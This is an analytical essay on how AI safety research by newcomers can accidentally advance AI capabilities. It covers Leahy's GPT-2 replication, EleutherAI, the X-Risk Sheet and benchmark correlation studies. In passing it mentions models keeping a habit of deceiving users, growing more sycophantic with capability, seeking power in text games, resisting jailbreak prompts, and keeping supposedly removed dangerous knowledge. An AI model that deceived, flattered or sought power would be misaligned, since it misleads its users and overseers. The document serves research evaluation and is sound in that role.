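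Newcomers also know less about what developers need. The H3 group could see a use for a test based on induction heads because they were already trying to improve state space models. Someone from another field could publish the same test without realising that anybody wanted it. But this ignorance can also make a newcomer overestimate a result. In 2019 a student withheld a model partly because he thought it might be dangerous, but it was worse than models anyone could already download.

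### An invented example: memory without forgetting

Suppose that a neuroscientist who has studied memory for ten years decides to work on AI safety. She learns that language models can lose their safety training. For example, a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may refuse fewer of them after a customer trains it further on legal documents. This is a case of what machine learning researchers call catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task can overwrite what a network learned before.

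Animals forget much less than AI models do when they learn something new. When a rat sleeps, its hippocampus replays patterns of activity from the day, and many neuroscientists think this helps the rest of the brain store new memories without damaging old ones. The neuroscientist proposes a training method that imitates replay so that models can learn new tasks without forgetting earlier ones, an ability called continual learning. A safety fund gives her a grant.

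She trains one model on five new tasks in the ordinary way and another with replay. Before this training, both refused 98% of dangerous requests.

| After training on five new tasks | Ordinary training | With replay |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests refused | 70% | 95% |
| Average score on the five tasks | 60% | 85% |

In her paper, she presents the first row as a safety result and the second as evidence that the method works. She sees the same success in both rows, because memory researchers judge a method by how much it helps an animal or a network remember.

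The problem she began with is real, but replay protects whatever the model learned earlier, not refusals in particular. Refusals and task scores both rose by 25 points, so she has no evidence that safety improved more than memory in general. Better memory is also useful to developers. An AI agent that remembered what it learned in its first month at a company would be more useful in its second, and its developer would not have to retrain it as often.

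The method might even make some risks worse. Developers test a model before they release it, and the results are less informative once the model has learned from six months of customers' data. Replay could also preserve a bad habit, such as deceiving the user, that further training would have removed.

Her reasoning failed at the step from "forgetting can remove safety training" to "less forgetting makes models safer". Writing a threat model would have required her to specify who causes the forgetting. A customer who wants to strip out the refusals will not use replay. For a careless customer, mixing some of the original safety examples into the legal documents might solve most of the problem without a general advance in continual learning.

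Her expertise could do more for safety elsewhere. Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, such as how to make a virus spread more easily, and then check that the model can no longer answer questions about it. A memory researcher would distrust this check. In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus found that he relearned forgotten lists faster than he had first learned them, so some trace of them had survived. She could apply the same test to models. If a model that never had the knowledge needs 1,000 examples to learn it, and one that has supposedly lost it needs only 50, the developer has hidden the knowledge without removing it. This project has a clear threat model, in which someone downloads a public model and retrains it to recover what the developer took out. A better test of forgetting would do little to make models more capable.

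She could also keep the original project but aim to protect refusals while the average score on new tasks stayed at 60%. If she succeeded, the result would be close to model B. This is harder than general replay, and she would probably need longer to publish anything, so if she was used to choosing tractable problems, she would be inclined to return to her first idea.

### The Singularity Institute changes its aim

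Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its original purpose was to build an AI more intelligent than people, and to do so soon, although people now remember it as one of the first organisations to work on AI safety. Yudkowsky was 20 and self-taught. He believed that if some things really are right or valuable, a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what they are and act on them. On that view, nobody needs a separate plan to make the machine good, and delaying its construction only wastes time.

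In 2001 he published *Creating Friendly AI*, a long document on how to make such a machine benevolent, but he still intended to build it. In essays from 2008 he described his earlier belief as a mistake that could have killed everyone, and explained why he had taken years to abandon it. When he first had doubts, he added safety to the existing plan as a precaution, without asking whether the plan still made sense. The institute gradually turned to research on making advanced AI safe, and in 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

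Yudkowsky and the neuroscientist made the same kind of mistake. Both assumed that a general improvement, in intelligence or in memory, would bring safety with it, and neither had described how things could go wrong. But Yudkowsky had not yet entered AI safety, which hardly existed as a field. There was no experienced safety researcher to correct him, so his history can't show whether orientation would have worked. The institute never built anything close to the machine it had planned, and the account of why it changed comes mainly from Yudkowsky, who changed it.

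### A student copies GPT-2

By 2019 there were people who could correct a newcomer. In February of that year, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually coherent text. It released a much smaller version but withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model because it was worried about spam, fake accounts and misleading news. It hoped the delay would give researchers time to discuss when such models should be public.

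Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, decided to make his own copy. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) says he had learned machine learning in his free time and had never worked with transformers or with Google's specialised chips. Google lent him the chips for free through a programme for researchers, without asking for formal qualifications. He estimated the project took about 200 hours and cost him €600 to €800. He planned to release the model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

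On 6 June he explained the plan in an essay of about 11,000 words, arguing that releasing the model might help society deal with misinformation. He asked readers to tell him if he was wrong. OpenAI contacted him almost immediately, and he talked to three of its staff for about an hour. They told him more about the possible dangers and how much internal discussion had preceded the decision, but he still wasn't convinced that he should withhold the model.

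Leahy then talked to Buck Shlegeris, who worked at MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute. Shlegeris persuaded him that the precedent mattered more than GPT-2 itself. He argued that somebody would eventually build a model that really was dangerous, and by then researchers would need to be used to waiting when a colleague had safety concerns. That habit would be harder to establish if a student overrode OpenAI's decision this time. On 13 June Leahy announced in *The Hacker Learns to Trust* that he would not release the model. He stood by most of his original arguments and had changed his mind mainly about the precedent.

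The model itself performed much worse than GPT-2. In an *Addendum* published the same day, Leahy reported that his model scored 43.8, 109.5 and 202.3 on three standard tests of text prediction, where lower scores are better. GPT-2 scored 18.7, 8.6 and 36.5. He doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest version of GPT-2, which was already public. He admitted to several beginner's mistakes, such as letting test data mix with training data. He had assumed that the same amount of hardware and similar code would give a similar result. But he thought somebody could use his model as a shortcut to a better one.

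So Leahy's decision to withhold his model protected the public from very little. In August, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University released their own copy of GPT-2, described in *OpenGPT-2*, so that others could build on it. They pointed out that OpenAI's strategy of delay relied on the model being difficult to copy. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* followed in November, as the last step in a staged release. Even if Leahy's model had been as good as GPT-2, withholding it would have kept such a model off the internet for about two months.

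The episode is more informative about how a newcomer changes his mind. Some forum readers thought that friendly attention from important people had done more than the arguments to change Leahy's mind. One of them said that it is easier to give up a model that doesn't work, and that withholding it made a better story than admitting it had failed. Another replied that an hour of friendly attention from OpenAI had not changed Leahy's decision. Leahy himself said that learning how weak the model was had at first made him more inclined to release it, since most of the danger had gone.

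Shlegeris reportedly confirmed that he would not have talked to Leahy if Leahy had not announced his plan publicly. A quieter student with the same plan might have received no advice. Leahy had also sincerely asked for objections, which many people don't do once they have spent 200 hours on a project.

### EleutherAI

Leahy's story up to June 2019 supports the case for orientation, but in July 2020 he founded EleutherAI with Sid Black and Leo Gao. It was an online group for people who wanted to make an open copy of GPT-3, OpenAI's next and much larger model. According to *EleutherAI* (2022), a paper about the group's work, most early members came from outside academic machine learning. They were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Many were new to AI research, and they soon produced models that other people wanted.

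Between 2021 and early 2022, the group released GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B. These releases made existing capabilities available to many more people, including people with no interest in safety. They did not advance the strongest models, because even GPT-NeoX-20B, for a time the largest open language model, had only 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3.

The group thought this was good for safety. EleutherAI's *Why release a large language model* gives several reasons. Some safety research, particularly interpretability, needs direct access to a large model, and some abilities appear only in larger models. People had been using GPT-3 without a catastrophe, so models of that size were evidently safe enough to study. And more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 had happened when OpenAI published its paper on the model, because the paper showed that anybody with enough money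 could build such a model by scaling up a simple design. EleutherAI would not, however, release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it was capable of.

The 99% is a guess, and the argument around it applies better to some users than to others. A large company could have trained its own GPT-3, and several did. An academic studying interpretability usually could not, which is why the release helped. But it also helped anyone else who could download a model but not afford to train one, such as a small company or a spammer. EleutherAI answered that the most dangerous 1% of actors would do nearly all of the damage and could get the technology anyway, but it gave no evidence that the damage would be so concentrated.

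Safety was not everyone's motive. Stella Biderman, writing to the US Senate on the group's behalf, said its founders felt that the decision not to release GPT-3 stifled both innovation and research on the capabilities, limitations and biases of such models. The two accounts can both be true, because volunteers can do the same work for different reasons. A newcomer who joined for the safety research would have worked on the same model as one who joined for the innovation.

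Leahy defended the releases while admitting that GPT-J might have been a mistake. Researchers had used it for interpretability work he admired, including a study of how to edit the facts a model has stored. He also said that five core members had changed jobs as a direct result of EleutherAI, four of them to work on alignment. In the comments on the forum post *How harmful are improvements in AI poll*, a critic worried about acceleration accepted that the group's open models contribute to safety research.

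On its website, EleutherAI reports over 100 million downloads of its models and more than 200 research papers, and says that community members started or contributed to projects such as the image generator Stable Diffusion. Nobody has worked out what share of those downloads went to safety research. The organisation now describes safety as one of its three areas of work, and it develops safeguards that survive further training of public models, the problem the invented neuroscientist could have helped with. Leahy later founded Conjecture, a safety company that kept its results private by default. In 2026 he joined ControlAI, which campaigns to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI.

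One forum participant took the founding of EleutherAI as a sign that Leahy had not fully absorbed the lesson of 2019, which seems too harsh. Shlegeris had persuaded him to respect other researchers' safety concerns, not to never release a model, and Leahy had thought about the case for GPT-3 separately. Still, after good advice and a lot of reflection, Leahy withheld a model that hardly mattered and then helped release several that did. Orientation can make newcomers think harder about consequences without leading them to the conclusions their advisers would have chosen.

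Yudkowsky began by trying to build advanced AI, and Leahy began by copying a language model, so neither was a newcomer whose safety project backfired. Their histories show that capable, well-meaning people can start with a mistaken idea of what is safe and later revise it, in Leahy's case within a week. But they aren't evidence of how often this happens, because both men became well known and wrote about their mistakes at length. A student who quietly released a model, or dropped a bad project after talking to a friend, would have left no such record.

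### Why the field wants outsiders anyway

The main argument against worrying about newcomers is that they seldom produce anything a leading AI company needs, and Leahy's failed copy is good evidence for it. He had free access to very powerful hardware and a published design to follow, but his model was still far worse than the original. Leading companies have hundreds of specialists who have already made the beginner's mistakes.

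Christiano guessed that he had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. Someone with a hundredth of his effect would bring it forward by about an hour. If all 2,000 safety researchers expected to go through fellowships in 2026 had that much effect, together they would bring it forward by nearly three months. But a hundredth of Christiano's effect is probably far too high for a typical newcomer, because a few people account for most of the influence in research. These figures would be considerably higher on his critic's larger estimate of RLHF's effect.

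Experienced researchers have more effect, and experience doesn't remove all the causes described above. A professor needs publications too, and a senior engineer at an AI company is under more pressure than a student to make models useful. Christiano had a threat model and had considered the objections to his work before he did it. Advice to a few dozen senior people might reduce capabilities externalities more than advice to thousands of beginners. The best reason to start with beginners is that they haven't yet chosen what to work on, and some of them will be senior in ten years.

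The field also needs knowledge that its members don't have. PabloAMC argued that alignment requires experts in machine learning and reinforcement learning rather than volunteers, even if this means some of the volunteers are the wrong people to solve the problem. Byrnes pointed out that companies, rather than universities, had made a disproportionate share of the progress in understanding models' internal mechanisms. Jaime Sevilla replied that academics had invented SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods for explaining a model's predictions. He also guessed that mathematicians would be a hundred times better at some of the theoretical problems if those problems became popular among them. Byrnes thought that whether a project belonged in a university, a company or a non-profit depended on the project and the person.

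The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, has done more than most to bring in researchers from other fields. In 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international research fund that invites proposals from fields such as complexity theory, cryptography, game theory, economics and cognitive science, and it publishes descriptions of open problems for each field. These descriptions address one cause of accidental capabilities work, which is that researchers start with a favourite technique and look for a safety use for it. With them, an economist can start with a safety problem that somebody has already connected to a threat model.

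Sevilla proposed a similar division of labour for the whole field, in which safety researchers would state the problems and build the benchmarks, and academics would solve them. He said the safety community should create the ImageNet of alignment and leave the AlexNet to academics. ImageNet was a collection of labelled pictures used in a yearly contest, and AlexNet was the neural network that won in 2012 by a wide margin and persuaded much of the field to take up deep learning. Outsiders could be just as valuable to alignment, since ImageNet's clear target attracted talented people who made rapid progress, but their progress was on a capability. Lukas Gloor also objected that a problem simple enough for outsiders to work on may be so much easier than the real one that it misleads them about how hard alignment is. Benchmark designers therefore need to make sure that the benchmark resembles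 the real problem, and that people can't raise their scores just by building a more capable model.

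## How can a researcher check a project before starting it?

Hendrycks and Mazeika designed a questionnaire and a pair of measurements to help researchers judge whether a safety project might advance capabilities. Researchers mostly use both on finished papers, but the questionnaire probably takes an afternoon at most, so they have little reason to wait until the work is done. The measurements require at least a small trial of the method.

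### The X-Risk Sheet

Authors attach an X-Risk Sheet to a paper to explain how the work affects existential risk (x-risk) and general capabilities. Seven of its 15 questions ask for a written answer, and the other eight have a box to tick. The first eight questions cover how the work might reduce risk and how fragile its results are, the next six cover the balance between safety and capabilities, and the last invites authors to add anything they left out.

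Two of the six questions on the balance need written answers. The overview question asks how the work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest arguing that it improves safety and has no appreciable capabilities externality, and saying what would change the author's mind. The red-teaming question asks for a way in which the work could hasten general capabilities or the onset of existential risks. (A red team is a group that attacks its own side's plans to find the weak points.)

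The other four have boxes, and a tick is some evidence of an externality:

- General tasks: does the work make progress on tasks that capabilities researchers already study?
- General goals: does it help with any of 19 listed aims, which include efficiency, reasoning, planning, helpfulness and carrying out clear instructions?
- Correlation with general aptitude: in people, does general cognitive ability or education strongly predict the skill in question?
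- Safety via capabilities: does the work advance safety along with, or as a result of, advancing other capabilities or the study of AI?

The question about aptitude uses people as the only existing example of general intelligence. Someone's general ability is a good predictor of how well they solve equations but a much weaker predictor of how honest they are, so a project on mathematics is more likely to advance capabilities by accident than one on honesty.

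The invented neuroscientist who wanted to stop models forgetting their safety training could have answered these questions before applying for her grant. She would have ticked the first two boxes, because capabilities researchers already study continual learning and a model that doesn't need retraining is more efficient. She would also have ticked the box for safety via capabilities, since her whole argument was that better memory would make models safer. She would probably have ticked the remaining box too, because people with good memories tend to do well on tests of general ability. For her other idea, checking whether a developer had really removed dangerous knowledge, she would have ticked few or no boxes.

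Four ticks would have alerted her to the problem while she could still easily change direction, but they would not have proved that her project was harmful. Every sheet includes a note that no single answer settles whether the work reduces existential risk, and the list of general goals is so broad that almost anything that improves a chatbot's behaviour could justify a tick.

A project can also fail because it makes models less capable. One of the earlier questions is whether the approach trades off strongly against capabilities or economic usefulness, since developers under competitive pressure may not adopt a method that makes their models worse. Hendrycks and Mazeika answered yes for adversarial training, which makes image classifiers harder to fool by training them on deliberately misleading pictures. The method lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures and makes training much more expensive,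 so most image classifiers in practical use are trained without it.

### What authors admit

Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in five sheets as examples, two of them for papers they had helped write. One of these papers introduced Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games that record whether an agent behaves morally. Under red teaming, they admitted that they had contributed to capabilities research by modifying a widely used software library to make text generation from GPT-2 more efficient, which they did to finish their experiments in a reasonable time. They still left the general goals box empty, although efficiency is on the list, because the change was a minor part of the project and other tools already gave similar speedups. That is a sensible judgement about what would have happened anyway, but the box isn't about that, and an author who wanted a clean sheet could use the same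 reasoning to leave almost any box empty.

Other researchers who used the sheet mostly reported small or indirect risks. *Representation Engineering* (2023) presents ways to read and adjust patterns of activity inside a model. According to its sheet, the work doesn't broadly improve capabilities because the underlying model stays fixed and the method only nudges its behaviour. The only danger it lists is that people might worry less about deceptive AI and race harder to build AI. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) tests models for knowledge useful in making weapons and tries to remove it. In its sheet, it lists the risk that the test could serve as a roadmap for misuse. Both are real concerns, but neither is a capabilities externality. The red-teaming question covers capabilities or existential risk, so researchers can answer it by discussing existential risk without considering capabilities.

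Some answers give very little detail. Hendrycks and Mazeika answered the red-teaming question with "N/A" on the sheet for a theoretical paper about why AI systems might seek power. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) acknowledges only that it might speed up AI development in the way any comprehensive model of society might.

Authors do occasionally report a serious externality. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) studied RLHF with several human teachers who know about different parts of a task. They simulated four such teachers training an agent to control a walking figure. The agent's average score rose from 259 to 890 when the algorithm sent each question to the teacher who knew most about it. In the sheet, they wrote that learning from human feedback had already remarkably improved language models, and that improving it further could hasten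 existential risk and might let people with less expertise train advanced systems for antisocial purposes. They still expected such work to be net positive, mainly because it could help AI do tasks that are hard to specify, such as alignment research. But they were uncertain, and referred readers to Hendrycks and Mazeika for the opposing argument.

Their paper appeared in the same month as ChatGPT. It probably had little effect on chatbots, because their experiments used small simulated bodies and they had no practical way to identify the best human teacher. As they pointed out, the paper's value depends largely on whether learning from human feedback is good for safety in general, and a sheet about one paper can't settle that.

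Candour like theirs may be rare partly because a researcher who discovers a serious externality while filling in the sheet may drop the project and never publish the answers. The published sheets therefore can't show how often the exercise works, though they do show that it depends on the author's honesty and imagination. That is a good reason for a newcomer to have somebody else answer the red-teaming question as well.

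### Measuring a method twice

The second tool relies less on the author's opinion. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend first measuring how much a method improves a safety metric, then measuring whether it can also raise general capabilities. For the second step, they suggest tests that correlate with general capabilities, such as accuracy on ImageNet or scores in Atari games. For a language model, the equivalent would be tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding.

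In one anomaly-detection example, the safety metric is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen anomaly as stranger than a randomly chosen ordinary picture. Guessing scores 50%, and a perfect detector scores 100%. A method designed to raise accuracy also improved anomaly detection, but only by about as much as expected from the trend across ordinary classifiers, so it made the model no safer than ordinary progress would have.

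They also filled in a sheet for a second paper of their own, Outlier Exposure, which shows how a method might beat the trend. The method trains a detector on a wide variety of unusual inputs, and the detector then gets better at recognising kinds of anomaly it has never seen. Learning what unusual inputs look like doesn't obviously help a model classify ordinary ones.

The same calculation works for any safety metric. Suppose that across existing models, each extra point of accuracy comes with 1.5 points on some safety metric. Then:

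Differential gain = safety gain − (1.5 × accuracy gain)

Two invented methods both raise the safety score by 8 points:

| | Safety gain | Accuracy gain | Safety gain expected from accuracy | Differential gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 7.7 |
| Method B | 8 | 5 | 7.5 | 0.5 |

Nearly all of A's improvement is differential progress, while B mostly does what a more accurate model would have done anyway.

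These figures are uncertain. The 1.5 comes from fitting a line to a scatter of models. If the true figure were 1.8, A's differential gain would still be about 7.6 points, but B's would be −1, so B would have done worse than ordinary progress. The accuracy gains are uncertain too, because 0.2 points on a 1,000-question test is only two questions, and a different set of questions could easily move the result by a couple of points. If A actually raised accuracy by 2 points, its differential gain would fall to 5. It would still be a good safety method, but it would have an externality. Showing that a method has no externality therefore takes a larger test than showing that it makes differential progress.

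Accuracy is also only one kind of capability. The faster code in the Jiminy Cricket project would not appear in this table, because it saved computing time without changing what the model could do.

Before starting, a researcher can use published scores to estimate how a safety measure changes as systems become more capable, which can reveal things that a questionnaire misses. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tests whether a system contradicts itself, which is useful when nobody knows the right answer. For example, a chess program's evaluation of a position should not change after it plays the move it recommended. In the accompanying X-Risk Sheet, the researchers write that they deliberately left every capabilities idea out of the paper, and concede only that later attempts to pass such tests might improve capabilities. But in their results, the program Leela's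 evaluation shifted noticeably in 53.9% of cases when it examined only one position before judging, and in 6.5% when it examined 3,200. A team could therefore improve its score just by making the program stronger. The test can still be useful, but anyone planning to reduce contradictions would need to show an improvement at a fixed playing strength.

### How many safety benchmarks track capabilities?

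Ren and colleagues looked for trends like this in more than 20 safety benchmarks. Hendrycks and Mazeika were co-authors, and the idea was Hendrycks's, so the study extends their earlier work and isn't an independent check on it.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capabilities benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, medicine, mathematics and common sense. They rescaled the scores so that each benchmark had the same average and spread, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination that varies most between models. This combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation, because models that do well on one of these benchmarks tend to do well on the others. They called it the capabilities score. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56, and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85.

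Next they ranked the models by capabilities score and by their result on each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation. The correlation is 100% when the rankings are identical, −100% when one reverses the other, and close to zero when they are unrelated. They scored every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer, so where a benchmark measured attacks, they used the share that failed rather than the share that succeeded.

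As a reference point for a high correlation, Ren and colleagues noted that the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American school tests, correlate at 81.5%. The capabilities benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low, which is a convention rather than the result of a statistical test. The table shows some of their results for chat models.

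| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities (%) |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts correctly | 88.8 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2 |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | 78.7 |
| Chatbot Arena | Gives answers that users prefer | 62.1 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33.2 |
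| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less stereotyping | 28.5 |
| Calibration error | States confidence that matches accuracy | 20.1 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to get around restrictions | −31.4 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids seeking power in text games | −49.9 |
| Sycophancy | Avoids repeating the user's opinion | −66.8 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5 |

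They concluded that around half of the benchmarks were closely tied to capabilities. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which are common measures of alignment with human preferences, behaved like ordinary capabilities tests. QuALITY, which researchers use in experiments on supervising very capable AI, tracked capabilities even more closely.

The negative correlations may be more useful to somebody choosing a project. More capable models were more sycophantic, so waiting for better models is unlikely to solve that problem. A safety property that correlates strongly with capability will probably improve anyway, so Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that will persist.

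The choice of metric matters as much as the choice of problem. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while another measure, the root mean squared calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score, where lower is better, is the sum of a calibration term and a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so their calibration terms are zero. The second term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first model and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the second, so the second model gets a better Brier score only because it is more accurate.

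Such results are hard to guess in advance. The jailbreak tests had negative correlations with capabilities, while AdvGLUE, which also tests resistance to attack by adding typos and distracting sentences to an older language test, had a correlation of 65.5%. The older test without the attacks had almost the same correlation, 61.7%. Ren and colleagues took this as a reason to distrust verbal arguments about what counts as safety work. They want the designers of every new safety benchmark to report its correlation with capabilities.

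Ren and colleagues also think that honest labels would not be enough. One version of BBQ, a test for stereotypes, asks questions whose answers are in the text. Its designers included it for comparison with the real bias test, but Google DeepMind reported it as a safety result, even though its scores had a 76.8% correlation with general capabilities. Ren and colleagues blame such mistakes partly on public relations, on applicants who describe capabilities work as safety to win grants, and on readers who assume that anything a famous safety researcher writes must be about safety.

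### What later studies found

The original 2024 study used models such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, which newer systems have since overtaken. Nobody appears to have repeated the whole analysis on current models. The 2026 follow-ups mostly accept its main finding but complicate the details.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. They grouped benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing and found that those in the same safety group often ranked models quite differently. In some cases, benchmarks with a similar format agreed more than benchmarks on the same subject. They also confirmed the problem with BBQ, whose accuracy score tracked tests of reasoning more closely than it tracked other tests of bias. BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model. A gain on one benchmark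 may not appear on another that claims to measure the same thing, so it's safer to choose several for the two-step measurement.

The number of models tested also matters. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for AI agents. With seven models, they found an apparent trade-off between two of the benchmarks, with a correlation of −64%. With 18 models, the correlation was 2%. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 50%, positive or negative.

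Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, which is better but still a small sample. Even if the models were independent, a measured correlation of 40% would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about zero to nearly 70%. Several models came from the same families, which makes the estimates even less certain. The MT-Bench result is far enough above the line to be safe, but Discrim-Eval, at 33.2%, and AdvGLUE++, a harder version of AdvGLUE, at 45.8%, could each easily have fallen on the other side.

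Wang and colleagues also found that the answer can depend on the metric within a single benchmark. R-Judge asks a model to read records of what AI agents did and decide which were unsafe. Its headline score, which rewards catching unsafe records and raising few false alarms, had a 76% correlation with a test of general knowledge. The share of harmless records that a model correctly identified had a correlation of only 16%. The headline score was also a poor measure because a program that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models.

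The choice of capabilities score seems to matter less. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), a study of the preferences that models show, replaced its measure of capabilities with six others, and 14 of its 15 correlations kept the same sign. One of the six was each model's release date, which suggests a possible objection to the 2024 study. Newer models are more capable but have also had more safety training, so a high correlation might partly reflect successful safety work. Ren and colleagues partly answer this by repeating the analysis on base models, which haven't had the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. TruthfulQA still had a correlation of 69.7%, so for that benchmark, at least, pretraining is enough to produce most of the effect.

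Other researchers have built on the study without testing it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) uses it as a model for an audit of what academic papers claim about AI capabilities. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, accept that safety scores tend to rise with capabilities, and propose measuring uplift, or how much a model helps people cause harm. In their experiments, some participants would attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task with AI and others without it. If the group with AI did five times as well, the uplift would be 5. This would give a better idea of how dangerous a model is, but it is expensive, and it doesn't measure whether a new safety method advances capabilities.

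### Where the checks fall short

The 2024 study compares finished models, while a researcher with a new project wants to know what one method does to one model. The results can differ in either direction. Ren and colleagues note that the Brier score, which is misleading across models, may work well for comparing calibration methods on a single model. The invented neuroscientist, by contrast, measured how many dangerous requests a model refused. If refusals behave like resistance to jailbreaks, her benchmark would have a low correlation with capabilities and easily pass the study's test, even though her method also raised the average score on new tasks by 25 points. She would have found that gain only with the two-step measurement, and only if she had counted learning new tasks as a capability.

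A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A test that scored models at random would have a correlation of about zero. Models score better on the WMDP benchmark when they know less about dangerous subjects, so the half-billion-parameter Qwen model can do well without anyone having made it safe. WMDP is fine for checking whether a method has removed dangerous knowledge from a capable model, but bad for choosing between models.

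Both tools can also miss what happens when other people build on an idea. The research on induction heads, which later informed the H3 architecture, explained how existing models work, so it offered no new method to test for an effect on accuracy. The sheet in *Representation Engineering* was right that nudging a fixed model doesn't make it more capable, but researchers have since used activation steering, a closely related technique, to produce training data, and training on that data changes the model.

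The question on red teaming is the only one in either tool that prompts authors to consider such later uses. Newcomers seldom know what researchers working on capabilities need. Showing the plan to someone who builds models would help, but it would also give that person the idea.

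## What do training programmes and mentors do to orient newcomers?

Training programmes can add other people's judgement to a newcomer's own before the newcomer settles on a project. A participant may go through selection, an introductory course, the choice of a threat model, a project with a mentor, review during the work, and advice on what to do next. The invented neuroscientist skipped all of this. Somebody could have caught her mistake at several of these stages, although the main programmes don't seem to make anyone specifically responsible for looking for such mistakes.

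### Who gets in

By 2023 critics were complaining that training programmes were trying to grow AI safety too fast. Kidd (2023), in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, accepted that three of their worries were real: the field might not have enough jobs for everyone it trained, some of those people might end up advancing capabilities, and naive or overly deferential newcomers might lower the quality of the field's thinking.

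On the second worry, Kidd argued that most MATS scholars (now called fellows) would have worked in AI anyway. The median scholar was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates. This is a good answer to the charge that MATS turns would-be doctors and lawyers into capabilities researchers. It doesn't address the scholar who would have been a mediocre machine learning researcher, becomes a good one at MATS, and then works on capabilities.

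MATS also tried to attract people who wanted to reduce catastrophic risk. It advertised mainly by word of mouth and on safety forums and job boards. It paid much less than the median scholar could have earned as an industry intern, and it expected applicants to know roughly what the introductory course AGI Safety Fundamentals taught. The application required serious answers to difficult questions about AI safety, and people who only wanted a career in machine learning had easier ways to get one.

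Such barriers can keep out people who don't care about safety, but the neuroscientist cared deeply about it. Her mistake was one of judgement, which an application that tests for motivation may not detect. Recruiting through safety forums also makes it harder to reach people like her, who know things that people in the field don't.

Kidd guessed that one more median MATS scholar working on safety would make up for five to ten more median capabilities researchers, because most capabilities researchers did things he considered pointless, such as image generation, and safety had more easy problems left. By that estimate, one additional safety researcher would be enough to offset five capabilities researchers whom a cohort produced by accident, and he thought it very unlikely that a cohort would produce even that many. But he didn't derive the ratio from anything, and a single alumnus who sped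 up AI as much as Christiano thinks he did would matter more than many median ones.

MATS has since made it easier to apply. MATS (2026) shortened the application for its summer 2026 programme so that most people could finish it in one or two hours. For the autumn programme, MATS (2026) welcomed technical researchers with no experience of machine learning, and offered $5,000 a month plus housing, meals and travel. Applicants who get through the first stage may still face reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews, depending on the mentor they apply to. A coding test won't show whether applicants think about how their work could backfire, but an interview might if the mentor asks about it.

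One argument for being less selective is that if safety research grows more slowly than the AI companies do, its share of the total effort shrinks. *AI safety undervalues founders* recalls an influential 2022 memo which warned that mass movement building would dilute the quality of the field, and points out that the leading companies have since grown two- or threefold each year, apparently without worrying about dilution. However, a safety programme has more reason than a company to be careful about whom it admits. A company finds out fairly quickly whether its new staff are improving the product, while a programme may never find out whether its alumni's projects did more for safety or for capabilities.

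### The introductory course

BlueDot Impact describes its courses as the main entry point into the field and says it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022. Its *Technical AI Safety* course is free and takes 30 hours over six days or six weeks. For each of the six units, participants spend two to three hours reading and writing, then join about eight others on Zoom for a two-hour discussion led by an AI safety expert.

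A course like this could keep newcomers from making the most basic mistake, which is to count any improvement to a model as a safety improvement. It could also teach them that a successful safety method can advance capabilities, but the syllabus gives that idea little space. The outline in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1* lists six units: the technical challenge with AI, training safer models, detecting danger, understanding AI, minimising harm, and starting to contribute. No unit or part of a unit has a heading about capabilities externalities or differential progress.

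The closest reading is an optional one in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4*, which covers interpretability. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues, among many other objections, that interpretability could be harmful because using it successfully for safety could also prove useful for capabilities. One of the required readings, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, is critical too, but it questions whether the research programme makes sense. Only participants who do the optional reading therefore encounter the argument that successful interpretability work could advance capabilities.

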